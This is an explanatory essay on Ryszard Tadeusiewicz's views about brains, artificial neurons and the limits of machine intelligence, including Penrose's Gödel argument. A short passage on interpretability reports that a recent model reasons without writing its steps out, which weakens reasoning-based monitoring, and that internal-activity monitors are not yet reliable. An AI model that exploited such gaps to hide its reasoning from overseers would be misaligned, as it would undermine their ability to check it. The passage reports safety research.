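# Ryszard Tadeusiewicz on brains, artificial neurons and the limits of machine intelligence

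## Who Tadeusiewicz is and what biocybernetics means

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple connected units, and most of today's artificial intelligence uses them. They began as models of the brain. Biologists described how nerve cells work, engineers wrote simplified mathematical versions of the cells, and these versions turned out to be able to learn to solve practical problems. Given this origin, can we work out the networks' limits by studying the brain?

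Ryszard Tadeusiewicz, a Polish engineer at the AGH technical university in Kraków, has worked on questions related to this one since the early 1970s. He came to AI through biocybernetics, the study of control and information processing in living organisms, together with the design of technical systems modelled on them. He has built neural networks, taught others to build them, and written a good deal for the general public about what machines can and cannot do.

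### From speech recognition to textbooks

In conversation with Kniaź (2025), in *Historia potrafi zaskakiwać* ("History can surprise"), Tadeusiewicz dated his first AI papers to 1973, when he wrote about neural networks and recognising spoken Polish by computer. His group's early work also used AI methods to help bring new technology into the Lenin Steelworks, and from 1974 he worked with the Institute of Oncology in Kraków on choosing treatment for especially difficult tumours. The medical work fitted his background, as he had studied at Kraków's medical academy as well as at AGH (the Polish initials for "Academy of Mining and Metallurgy"), and he later headed a department of biocybernetics there.

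In *Refleksje nad sztuczną inteligencją* ("Reflections on artificial intelligence"), Tadeusiewicz (2023) looks back on his papers from the 1970s. One describes what he considers one of the earliest Polish systems for recognising speech. Another uses pattern recognition, the automatic sorting of cases into classes, to choose a therapy for breast cancer. In 1976 he suggested a program that would advise judges. In 1978 and 1979 he and S. Mazoń described a program that held a typed conversation with a person in Polish. Tadeusiewicz calls it the first working Polish system of its kind and a sort of proto-prototype of ChatGPT. The comparison with ChatGPT is generous, because although both programs converse in typed text, ChatGPT learned Polish from an enormous quantity of writing, and nobody in 1978 had the text or the computers for that.

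His wider influence in Poland came through books. *Books (monographs, textbooks and university lecture notes) written by prof. Tadeusiewicz* (Tadeusiewicz, 2024) lists well over a hundred titles going back to 1974, counting lecture notes, translations and new editions. The important one here is *Sieci neuronowe* ("Neural networks"), published in 1993. It went through two editions in its first year, and by his own account the first 5,000 copies, which the publisher expected to last three years, sold out in two weeks. Later textbooks, in 1998 and 2007, came with example programs so that readers could experiment with networks at home, and an English one followed in 2014. The career summary printed with Kniaź's interview credits him with starting the whole field in Poland. It is not a neutral source, because the interview was published by the Polish Information Processing Society, which has made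 him an honorary member. The two editions in one year are probably better evidence of the book's reach.

He also still works with neural networks. *List of Scientific Articles and Papers* (Tadeusiewicz, 2025) includes recent joint papers on networks that outline liver tumours in medical scans and on the automatic classification of thyroid disease. He therefore comments on the limits of neural networks after about fifty years of using them, mostly on narrow medical and industrial problems.

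### From bionics to biocybernetics

*Biocybernetyka*, a booklet Tadeusiewicz wrote for general readers, explains what biocybernetics is and where it came from. He has used the title at least three times, for lecture notes in 1978, for this booklet and for a university textbook in 2013. He dates the booklet to 1988 in his list of books, and the ISBN there matches the one in the booklet. Its remarks about what machines cannot do therefore refer to the computers of the 1980s.

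Jack E. Steele, a major in the US Air Force, coined the word "bionics", and a congress in Dayton, Ohio, adopted it on 13–15 September 1960. More than seven hundred biologists, engineers, mathematicians, physicists and psychologists accepted his definition of bionics as a new science of technical systems that reproduce the functions of living organisms, share their characteristics and are designed by analogy with them.

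The founders of bionics meant it to unite the disciplines, but it soon broke up into new ones, such as biomechanics and biomaterials. Some researchers studied limbs and walking machines, others the flight of birds and insects, and others how the skin of water animals reduces drag. Tadeusiewicz remarks that people in the new fields often lost touch with each other's ideas and even vocabulary. Biocybernetics was the part of bionics that studied how organisms and machines steer themselves, communicate, and process and store information. In his shortest definition, it is the science that lets engineers model technical systems on the structure and functions of biological ones. He also includes medical computing, the psychological foundations of AI, and machine senses that imitate human perception.

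The ear is a good example of what engineers hope to borrow. A person can distinguish two tones less than half a per cent apart, which is about 5 hertz at 1,000 hertz, and can also follow changes in a sound that take only a few thousandths of a second. Engineers in the 1980s could outperform the ear on either measure, but Tadeusiewicz thought it looked technically unachievable to match it on both at once, because every known method was either precise or fast. The membrane in the inner ear that first separates sounds by pitch is fast but very coarse. At 1,000 hertz it registers only differences of several hundred hertz, so nerve cells further along must sharpen the result. An engineer who knows this can try to build a network that sharpens a blurred signal in a similar way, which would be very useful for computer speech recognition.

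Biologists can gain from the exchange too. They mostly record what they know in words and drawings, and Tadeusiewicz argues that a verbal account can easily look complete when it isn't. To write a computer model, a researcher has to specify every quantity and connection, which reveals what nobody has measured. The researcher first tests the working model on situations that biologists have already observed. If the results disagree with the observations, the model is wrong and the researcher has to change it.

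He is careful about how much a working model proves, though. The modeller has separated the object from surroundings that influence it, kept the features that suit the purpose, and fitted them to the available mathematics and software. The model represents only our knowledge of the object, which is always incomplete. He therefore trusts a model much more in conditions close to those already observed than in new ones, where he recommends great caution. The same caution applies to reasoning from a simplified model of nerve cells to the limits of every machine that anyone will ever build, which is an extreme extrapolation.

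### Neurons, weights and learning

A nerve cell, or neuron, collects signals through many branches, the dendrites, and sends out its own signal as a brief electrical pulse along a single fibre, the axon. The axon may divide and reach many other cells, and each point of contact is a synapse. Some synapses push the receiving cell towards sending its own pulse, others hold it back, and their strength varies. Tadeusiewicz describes the outcome as a kind of plebiscite among the inputs.

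An artificial neuron is a much simplified imitation of a biological one, usually just a small piece of a computer program. It multiplies each input by a weight, a number that expresses how strongly that input affects the neuron. It then adds up the results and turns the sum into an output. A negative weight acts like a synapse that inhibits the cell. A neural network consists of many such neurons, connected so that the outputs of some are inputs to others. Engineers usually arrange them in layers, with data going in at the first layer and an answer coming out at the last.

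All the neurons in a network can calculate their outputs in the same way, so what the network does depends heavily on its weights, and learning consists of changing them. Suppose an engineer wants a network to estimate the air pollution in a city from its temperature, rainfall, population and number of factories. The engineer collects these figures for cities with known pollution levels. A training program feeds in the figures for one city, compares the network's answer with the measured level, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It does this for every city, then repeats the whole process, often thousands of times. The engineer then tests the network on cities that weren't used in training, because a network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

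In the 1988 booklet, Tadeusiewicz describes another kind of learning, closer to reward and punishment. Weights increase along the paths that carried signals when the network succeeded and decrease along those that carried signals when it failed. Over time, the network's behaviour becomes more purposeful. Neither method requires anyone to write a rule for solving the problem.

The drawback is that nobody can easily work out the rule afterwards either. Tadeusiewicz told Kniaź that he tried hard to do this in the 1990s. On simple tasks, he could examine the weights layer by layer and get a rough idea of what the network had learned to do. This worked less and less as the tasks got harder, and he admits to some spectacular failures with networks that were solving problems he could not solve himself. He had to warn the people who received these tools that they were getting a black box and should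 check each answer.

A large language model is a very large neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. They then usually train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known result.

### One island among many

Tadeusiewicz's favourite image for AI is an archipelago, and he does not see the field as a project of copying the brain. He recounts that a series of magazine articles, published from December 2020 to April 2021, became the book *Archipelag sztucznej inteligencji* ("The archipelago of artificial intelligence"). In 2024 he reused the title for a chapter in a collective volume.

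On this view AI is a single field in name only. People wanted machines to serve them better and took ideas from wherever they could find them, so most of the methods have nothing in common and it is hard to move from one to another. Symbolic AI, the oldest island, manipulates symbols by logical rules to prove theorems or play chess, without modelling nerve cells. Expert systems draw conclusions from "if A, then B" rules supplied by specialists. Genetic algorithms imitate evolution by breeding and selecting candidate solutions, and fuzzy logic imitates the imprecise way people reason. Neural networks are the island that grew out of brain research. Some methods combine two approaches, and Tadeusiewicz compares these to the Colossus of Rhodes, with a foot on each of two islands.

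He gives the symbolic island steep shores, because a beginner needs a lot of mathematics, and high but narrow peaks, because a program that solves one hard problem is little help with the next. His example is a chess program that cannot play draughts. The neural island has gently sloping shores, because people can start using networks with hardly any knowledge, and its inland mountains are higher. In 2020 he placed deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, on the horizon as a huge island that was still hard to make out.

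The islands also differ in how well their answers can be explained, which matters for trust. An expert system can list the rules that led to its answer, as Tadeusiewicz pointed out to Kniaź, but for systems that learn from large collections of data, an explanation is either impossible or very fragmentary. So asking whether "AI" can explain its decisions makes little sense without specifying the method.

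The map is out of date in one respect, because large neural networks now do much of the work that once belonged to other islands, including writing programs and answering specialist questions. Tadeusiewicz conceded in the same interview that ChatGPT took him completely by surprise. But his reason for drawing the map still holds. In 2023 he characterised AI programs by their results, which resemble what suitably qualified people achieve through intelligent work, and this leaves open how a program produces them. Already in 1988 he regarded copying organisms as a temporary measure, useful until engineers found their own solutions, much as the first aircraft builders had copied birds.

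### Three separate questions

If a machine can reach the same result as a brain by a different route, then the question about the brain and the future of neural networks is several questions: how well a network models the brain, how capable it is, and whether it is dangerous. To answer the first, researchers have to compare the network with real nerve cells and real brains. To answer the second, they have to give it tasks and see how it does. Whether it is dangerous depends on what the machine does, what people have connected it to, and whether they can notice a failure and stop it in time.

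One of these does not imply the next, though people often argue as if it did. They say that a network is unlike a brain and so cannot really be intelligent, or that it isn't really intelligent and so cannot do much harm. Tadeusiewicz offers a counterexample to the first inference, again from research on hearing. Under one hypothesis of the time, a nerve fibre picks out a particular pitch when the mechanical wave in the ear's membrane and the electrical wave in the fibre travel at the same speed and reinforce each other. Biologists had not settled whether this was true, but engineers had tried to build circuits on the same principle to analyse geophysical signals. Tadeusiewicz comments that such a hypothesis can be useful in technology even if it fails to explain the biology. The second inference is also unreliable, because a program that controls a rolling mill can injure somebody when it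 goes wrong, even though it resembles no brain and can do only one job.

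## What an artificial neuron keeps of the brain and what it leaves out

In *Biocybernetyka*, Tadeusiewicz models the nerve cell twice, first with signals that are either on or off, and then with signals that vary in strength.

### On-off signals

At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the fluid around it. When the cell fires, the inside rises to about 30 millivolts positive and then returns to its resting voltage, within roughly a thousandth of a second. The exact shape of the pulse doesn't seem to matter, because cells respond the same way to artificial pulses of different shapes. Tadeusiewicz therefore writes 1 for a pulse and 0 for no pulse, as in a computer.

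The model neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold p:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ p, otherwise y = 0.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 0.4 and 0.5, and a threshold of 1 (the numbers are illustrative, not Tadeusiewicz's). If both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.9 and the output is 0. If we want the output to be 1, we can add 0.2 to each weight. The weights become 0.6 and 0.7, the sum rises to 1.3, and the unit outputs 1. With only one input on, the sum is 0.6 or 0.7, and with neither on it is 0, so the unit still outputs 0. It now computes logical AND for all four pairs of inputs.

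Changing the weights or the threshold can make the same unit compute a different function. If every weight is 1 and the threshold is 1, it computes OR, because any single active input is enough to make it fire. One unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs. The exceptions are exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its opposite.

No choice of weights lets a single unit with threshold p compute exclusive or, which requires it to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each weight must be at least p, because the unit has to fire when either input is on alone. With no input the sum is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so p must be greater than 0. With both inputs on, the sum is therefore at least 2p, which is more than p, and the unit fires when it shouldn't.

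A small network can compute exclusive OR, though. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and they connect to a third unit with weights of 1 and −1, respectively, and a threshold of 1. The third unit fires only when exactly one of the network's two inputs is on.

Real nerve cells may not need the extra units. According to Tadeusiewicz, researchers studying the logic of the model worked out that a single cell could compute any logical function if its inputs had switches that let one signal stop another from reaching its synapse. At the time, nobody knew of such a structure in a real cell. Physiologists then found synapses that do roughly this, among other things, through an effect called presynaptic inhibition. If each of two inputs can block the other, a signal gets through only when it arrives alone, so the cell computes exclusive-or.

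So this is a failure of a single simplified unit. Networks of such units don't share it, and the biological neuron that the unit imitates may not either. Anyone who argues from the artificial neuron to the limits of machines has to address both points.

### Signals that vary in strength

A single pulse is too brief and too easily disturbed for a brain to depend on. Physiologists found that nerve cells send series of pulses, whose frequency carries the value. In Tadeusiewicz's second model, inputs and outputs therefore represent pulse frequency as any value from 0 to 1. Below the threshold, the output is 0. Above it, the output rises with the sum until it reaches its maximum of 1, which is called saturation. He leaves the shape of the rising part open because the data didn't determine it and real cells differ.

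He uses this neuron to explain how a machine can learn to sort objects into classes, such as letters of the alphabet. Each class has its own neuron, and the neuron with the largest output gives the answer. If the wrong neuron wins, the training procedure subtracts the input values from its weights and adds them to the weights of the neuron that should have won. It also raises the wrong neuron's threshold by 1 and lowers the right neuron's threshold by 1. An input of 0 played no part in the mistake, so its weight stays the same. If the inputs describe the objects well enough to tell the classes apart, the errors eventually stop. The perceptron, an early learning machine, worked on this principle.

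Today's networks still use much the same unit. In *Sztuczne inteligencje i biologiczne mózgi* ("Artificial intelligences and biological brains", 2025), the Warsaw physicist Durka traces it to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who wanted to show that networks of simple units could carry out logic and computation, and who cited only three works, all on formal logic. In their version, all connections had the same weight, and a single inhibiting input could block the output. Modern units have adjustable weights and a different output curve, which engineers choose for efficient computation, regardless of how real cells behave. Durka attributes most of the progress to larger networks. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers.

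### Four things a model loses

The four limits that Tadeusiewicz sees in any model explain a good deal about what this unit leaves out.

A model of a nerve cell isolates it from its surroundings, including hormones. Tadeusiewicz compares the nervous system to a telephone network, which carries each message quickly to a particular receiver, and the hormonal system to radio, which reaches everyone but affects only those with the right equipment. Hormones act slowly but have deeper, lasting effects. Like alcohol, they can shift the firing threshold across a whole system of cells at once. In 1988 he suspected that engineers had focused too exclusively on copying the nervous system, because nature rarely builds anything superfluous.

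A model represents only our knowledge of the object. People usually reply to this warning that we know what matters, but Tadeusiewicz finds that suspicious, especially in biology, where researchers often can't tell an essential property from an accidental one. For example, before physiologists found the input switches, nobody could have listed them among the things the model was missing.

What goes into a model also depends on its purpose. The artificial neuron in *Neurocybernetyka teoretyczna* ("Theoretical neurocybernetics"), a textbook edited by Tadeusiewicz (2009), keeps only three properties of a real one: it combines signals, weights them and produces an output. These were enough for engineers, who mainly wanted to process data cheaply. Tadeusiewicz admits that the model leaves out genes and chemical and hormonal effects, so it couldn't predict how an organ will respond to a drug, which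 may depend on the patient's genes.

Finally, the modelling method affects the model, because modellers can end up thinking more about how to express something in their equations or programming language than about whether it is true of the brain. One example is the standard layered network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Engineers like it because it is easy to build and because they rarely know which connections a task needs. They include them all and use training to find the ones that matter.

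According to the 2009 textbook, a realistic computer model of one nerve cell takes more than 32,000 differential equations, whereas the artificial neuron uses one weighted sum. The number of equations measures how detailed the model is, and some of that detail may not contribute to what the cell computes. But even in 2009 Tadeusiewicz wrote that real neurons process signals in much richer ways than the threshold rule allows, so the name "neuron" rather overstates the artificial unit's resemblance to a nerve cell.

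A model can leave out nearly all of this and still reproduce a piece of behaviour. Tadeusiewicz gives the example of a small four-unit network he described in 1971, which imitates Pavlov's dog. Food makes the dog salivate, and after a bell has accompanied the food, the bell alone does too. Two of the units register the food and the bell, a third triggers the response, and the fourth serves as a memory. The food signal is strong enough to trigger the response by itself, but the bell signal isn't. The memory unit starts firing only when the food and bell signals arrive together, and it then keeps firing because its output feeds back into its input. Its signal and the bell's together reach the threshold, so the bell now triggers the response without any change in the network's weights.

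He then rejects it as a model of how dogs learn, because a single coincidence is enough to teach it and the memory lasts until something shuts down the whole network. A brain that worked like this would quickly fill up with accidental associations, though he allows that some short-term memory may rely on signals going round in loops. The network reproduced the dog's behaviour through the wrong mechanism, and the same could be true of a much larger network that produces human-like answers.

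### Speed, numbers and energy

In *I've Churned My Lump of Butter*, an October 2011 interview in Academia, the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, Tadeusiewicz compared brains and computers. Processors work at gigahertz speeds, or billions of operations a second, while neurons work at hundreds of hertz. Signals in cables travel at 300,000 kilometres per second, but nerve impulses travel at tens of centimetres per second. The brain has hundreds of billions of neurons. He concluded that computers would stay faster than brains, as jets are faster than walkers, but that brains were more creative.

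Tadeusiewicz's neuron count is too high. His own textbook had put it at about a hundred billion two years earlier, and Durka gives a little over 86 billion. Some cells can fire at hundreds of hertz, but that rate is closer to a maximum than an average, since a pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second and most cells in the cortex fire far less often than they could. Overstating the firing rate makes the brain look faster than it is.

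Tadeusiewicz's weakest figure is the speed of nerve impulses, which he gives as 30 centimetres per second. At that speed, a signal from the foot would need about three seconds to reach the spinal cord. Fibres with a fatty insulating sheath conduct at tens of metres per second, and the fastest reach about 100. Many fibres without a sheath manage around one metre per second, and only the thinnest are as slow as he said. Light in a glass fibre is also slower than he said, at about 200,000 kilometres per second. His conclusion still holds, because even if the nerve speed is raised a few hundred times, light in the fibre is more than a million times faster.

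More importantly, the comparison leaves out that neurons all work at the same time. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has a thousand inputs and each input carries one pulse a second (both figures are round guesses), the brain processes nearly a hundred trillion signals every second, far more than a processor that performs a few billion operations one after another. Computers can also work in parallel. Durka names graphics processors, which carry out huge numbers of calculations at once, as one of the two main causes of the 2012 breakthrough, along with the mass of labelled photographs from the internet.

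The brain is still remarkably energy-efficient, running on about 20 watts. A single graphics processor used for large networks can draw 700 watts or more, and companies train their models on thousands of them. A fair comparison would count the energy used per task, including learning, and the result would vary a lot from task to task. But an engineer looking for what is still worth copying from the brain could reasonably start with its energy efficiency.

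### Birds and aircraft

Tadeusiewicz compared AI engineers to the early aircraft builders, who had no theory of flight but could look at birds. The machines of Le Bris, Ader and Lilienthal closely resembled birds, but the resemblance was fading by the time of the Wright brothers and Blériot. Later designers had aerodynamics and wind tunnels, and no longer needed birds as models. In 1988 Tadeusiewicz thought AI was still at the stage of imitating nature. People needed machines that could recognise images and understand speech, engineering alone couldn't provide them, and animals showed that it was possible. He expected solutions better suited to technical materials to come later, and thought they might surpass the biological originals in many ways.

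Durka uses the same comparison more bluntly, arguing that comparing AI systems directly with the brain makes about as much sense as calling aircraft artificial birds. Durka adds that nobody expects a mature aircraft industry to produce planes that lay eggs.

The evidence supports the main point that a poor model of the brain can be a good machine. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a full map of their connections since 1986. According to Durka, researchers still could not reproduce even the worm's basic behaviours in a computer by early 2025. Yet by then artificial networks were classifying images as well as people do.

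Artificial neural networks also seem to interpret images differently from people. Durka describes experiments in which changing a single pixel in an X-ray of a healthy lung made a network diagnose pneumonia. No radiologist would make that mistake, so the network must have been using different features of the image. A machine that is good on average can therefore fail in cases where a person wouldn't.

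The comparison with aircraft holds only partly, however. Aircraft designers stopped copying birds because they acquired a theory of flight. AI engineers have kept the weighted sum, a crude version of what a biological neuron does, and have improved their machines largely by making them bigger and training them on more data.

### The case for closer imitation

Tadeusiewicz never said that engineers could discard biology, though the aircraft comparison can suggest it. At the end of the 1988 booklet he called it plain recklessness to give up evolution's stock of "solutions" and "patents". In 2009 he was just as firm about models meant to explain the brain. He considered it irrational to invent the wiring after biologists had put so much work into tracing the real connections.

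He also had a practical reason. By an approximate formula he quotes, K neurons can be wired together in 2 to the power K² ways. For only 20 neurons that is about 10¹²⁰, too many to find a good design by trying them all, so an animal's working design is a useful hint.

His best example is the eye of the horseshoe crab, which has many facets, each with its own light receptor. The physiologists Hartline and Ratliff discovered that a facet's signal to the brain drops when light falls on the neighbouring facets. Tadeusiewicz models this as a row of units. Each unit weights its own receptor's signal by 1 and the signal from the receptor on either side by −0.5. In even light the sum is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the units send nothing. On the bright side of an edge, one neighbour is dark and the sum is 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. With a threshold below 0.5, only the units at the edges of objects fire. The crab's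 small brain gets an outline of possible food and enemies, and doesn't have to process the shifting light on the sea bed.

Tadeusiewicz wanted to put such networks behind the cameras of industrial robots, whose computers were also too small to process whole pictures. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet still apply one small pattern of weights all over an image, although training sets the weights.

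He thought there was much more to gain from the senses. He quotes estimates that human receptors take in about a billion bits of information per second, of which we consciously register a few dozen at most. Some of this reduction happens in the receptors themselves, many of which respond strongly when a stimulus appears and then weaken or stop responding if nothing changes. Engineers use a related principle to save energy in "neuromorphic" chips, whose units stay idle until a pulse arrives.

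In each of these cases, somebody understood a principle and copied it. Attempts to copy everything have a worse record. Durka recalls that Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the Human Brain Project, told an audience in 2009 that building a brain was possible within ten years, and that it would then send a hologram to talk to them. The project received about a billion euros and didn't deliver this. Durka blames the mistaken assumption that, because we can simulate single neurons and small groups, a big enough computer would let us simulate the rest. The example of the worm suggests that more computing power isn't enough.

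### How well people understand artificial networks

Another reason to keep the artificial neuron simple is that a model as complicated as the brain would be just as hard to understand. Tadeusiewicz suggests treating a neural network as a brain in a test tube, much as a chemist can follow a reaction in a small tube that would be lost among hundreds of others in the ocean. In 2011 he told Academia that it is "relatively easy" to understand what happens in a simple, artificial, fully controlled network, and that researchers can then look for analogies in the brain.

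Tadeusiewicz is right about simple networks. Anyone with a pencil can follow the four units of the Pavlov network. But he knew that networks that solve harder problems are more difficult to follow, because he had failed to interpret the weights of such networks in the 1990s.

Researchers have since begun to study the largest networks themselves. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has a team whose main aim was to understand such networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. Smith (2025), writing with Neel Nanda and six other colleagues, explains in *A Pragmatic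 Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

This result is striking because these researchers have access that brain scientists lack. They can read every weight, repeat any calculation exactly and switch off any unit to see what happens. Even with this access, a large artificial network is hard to understand and presents many of the same problems as the brain, so inaccessibility can't be the whole reason the brain is hard to understand.

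One partial method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a model's middle layers would affect its output, and uses this to read out the concepts represented there. The estimate is an average over many positions in texts, some of which add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version that sorts the model's internal states into groups, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original, although they present this as an early result.

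The need for such tools is growing. People can also monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

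## Whether machine intelligence has a ceiling

Between 2011 and 2023 Tadeusiewicz said that machines lacked creativity, that they would soon overtake us, that the most famous of them were parrots, and that nobody had yet built a machine that thinks. How consistent these claims are depends on whether he meant limits of the machines that existed at the time, which later ones might overcome, or limits in principle, which no machine could ever overcome.

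### From creativity to parrots

When Academia asked him in October 2011 whether AI could become comparable to human intelligence, Tadeusiewicz named creativity as the brain's advantage. He meant making something, such as a scientific theory or a piece of music, "from seemingly nothing". He added that perhaps machines would manage this in the future too.

He also told the story of the General Problem Solver, a program by Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell, as a tale of pride and downfall. The three men wanted it to solve any problem, and he said it never solved one. This is too harsh, because the program solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, though it never became general. The story may explain why he trusts narrow programs more than announcements of general intelligence.

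By April 2022 he was much bolder. In the lecture slides *Rozwój sztucznej inteligencji* ("The development of artificial intelligence"), Tadeusiewicz (2022) wrote that machines would undoubtedly soon overtake us intellectually, because they were getting wiser faster than people. He cited the progress of chess programs and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Neither is strong evidence, because chess is one narrow skill, as he stresses with his own archipelago image, and Moore's law is about hardware.

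The same slides contain a better argument, though he doesn't use it as one. He told his audience that solutions bred by genetic algorithms are, as a rule, better than those people invent, and that a mutation can produce a feature that no member of the population had before. "As a rule" is an exaggeration, but if it happens even sometimes, a program can find something its makers hadn't thought of, which is a large part of what he had called creativity in 2011.

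Tadeusiewicz's tone changed after ChatGPT appeared. In October 2023 he wrote that large language models are essentially stochastic parrots, a phrase made famous by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues in a 2021 paper. He remarked that some people believe larger models will keep producing results as spectacular as ChatGPT's debut. He clearly doubted this but gave no argument. He closed by recalling that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field expected thinking machines within a few years, and that nobody had still built one.

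Tadeusiewicz's sharpest remarks are in *Na marginesie dyskusji o sztucznej inteligencji* ("On the margins of the discussion about artificial intelligence"; Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz, 2023), which he wrote with Wacław Iszkowski, a fellow computing specialist. They use "parrot" to mean a system that thoughtlessly repeats fragments of the texts it has analysed, and builds an answer by looking for the element most likely to follow the previous ones. They call ChatGPT a blind alley and say that "real" AI is developing in professional applications.

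They also compare AI to an artificial heart, which they say everyone knows will "never" fully replace a human one. They make the comparison while complaining that people interpret the name "artificial intelligence" too broadly, and say they would have preferred "electronic intelligence". Taken literally, the heart comparison is still the only one of these statements worded as a limit in principle, but it rules out only complete replacement. A real heart responds to nerves and releases a hormone that helps control blood pressure, but a mechanical one can pump well without doing either.

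The Polish engineers distinguish weak AI, which solves practical problems efficiently, from strong AI, which would be fully equivalent to human intelligence, and say that only weak AI matters to engineers like themselves. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms in 1980, used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. On the engineers' definition, a program could outperform every expert at every practical task and still count as weak AI because it was not fully equivalent to human intelligence.

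Most of these statements are compatible. "Soon" in 2022 can refer to performance and "never" in 2023 to full equivalence, and machines that will soon overtake us may not have done so yet. His dismissal of the most capable general-purpose programs then built as parrots is harder to reconcile with the rest, because only eighteen months earlier, in April 2022, Tadeusiewicz had no doubt that machines would overtake us. He could answer that he expected a different AI method to do it, but that prediction has turned out badly.

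### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Tadeusiewicz says "never" only once and gives no argument for it. The British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued for a much stronger "never" in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

He starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". Suppose F is sound, meaning it proves only truths. If F proved G, G would be false and F would have proved a falsehood. So F doesn't prove G, and G is true.

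Suppose a program captures every method mathematicians use to establish truths beyond doubt. The program corresponds to a formal system F. If mathematicians know that F is sound, they can follow the reasoning above and see that G is true, even though F can't prove it. They therefore have a method that the program lacks, which contradicts the assumption. Adding G as an axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has its own true sentence that it can't prove. Penrose concludes that mathematicians don't establish truths by following any procedure they could know to be sound.

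Penrose tries to answer two obvious objections. The first is that mathematicians make mistakes. He replies that they can recognise and correct them, and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can establish in principle. The second is that the brain's program might be sound but too complicated for anyone to know that it is. He replies that if robots acquired such a program by learning, their builders would still know the learning procedure. The builders could in principle use it to work out everything the robots would come to assert with complete confidence, and then apply Gödel's reasoning to the result.

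*Shadows of the Mind* adds a version in which nobody has to inspect the program first. Suppose I am a formal system F. I trust my own methods, so I also trust everything that follows from F together with the assumption that I am F. These statements form a larger system with its own Gödel sentence. I can see that this sentence is true, but the larger system can't prove it, even though that system was meant to contain everything I could establish on that assumption. So I am not F, whichever system F is.

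This is a serious argument, and Tadeusiewicz doesn't refute it. He summarises Gödel's theorem in half a sentence and asks whether it really rules out AI. He mentions that *The Emperor's New Mind* attracted strong criticism but names none of the critics. He also suggests that Penrose's authority is confined to physics, but Gödel's theorem is a result in mathematics, and Penrose was a professor of mathematics at Oxford.

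His doubt is justified, however. The reasoning establishes that *if* F is sound, then G is true, and a computer can prove that conditional too. Mathematicians go further than the computer only if they know that F is sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, reviewing *Shadows of the Mind* in 1994, objected that a program simulating a mathematician might be far too long for anyone to understand, let alone recognize as sound. Even an engineer who knows exactly how a training program adjusts weights may be unable to guarantee that the trained network will produce only true statements.

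In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, David Chalmers (1995) traced the weakness of the second version to its assumption that I know my own methods are sound. Chalmers argues that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a machine. We should therefore give up the belief that we can be certain our methods are sound, and nothing follows about computers.

Alan Turing had already answered the basic argument in 1950, in the paper that Tadeusiewicz credits with the first formulation of the idea of AI. Turing accepted that any given machine has questions it can't answer, but pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. Penrose's argument requires the first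 alternative, but nobody has ruled out the second.

### The brain and quantum physics

If understanding isn't computation, the brain must do something that a computer can't simulate. Penrose accepted that the mind depends on physical processes, so he looked for a physical process that no computation could reproduce. The known laws of physics didn't seem to offer one. Even ordinary quantum mechanics isn't enough, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly.

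He therefore proposed new physics at the boundary between quantum and everyday behaviour. A quantum particle can be in a combination of two states, called a superposition, while a table is always in one place. Penrose suggested that gravity makes large superpositions unstable, so that they collapse into one state after a time of about

t = ħ/E,

where ħ is a very small constant from quantum theory and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of matter. The greater the mass and the separation, the larger E is and the sooner the collapse comes. He thought the outcome of the collapse might be neither computable nor random. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he located the process in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

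Tadeusiewicz replies that quantum mechanics describes the microscopic world, while the brain and its processes are macroscopic. But the brain's size alone doesn't refute Penrose's theory, which is specifically about how microscopic quantum states could have macroscopic effects. Lasers and superconductors are large objects whose behaviour depends on quantum effects, and Penrose himself pointed out that a cell in the retina can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light.

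The physicist Max Tegmark raised a much better objection in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), which estimates how long a superposition could last in warm, wet tissue. By his estimate, collisions with surrounding molecules and the pull of nearby charges destroy it within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas nerve cells need a thousandth of a second or more to act. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition. Their own estimate was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short unless the tissue around the microtubules provides extra shielding, as they proposed it might. The theory remains possible, but it needs unconfirmed physics, unusual protection inside cells, and some way for the result to influence thought.

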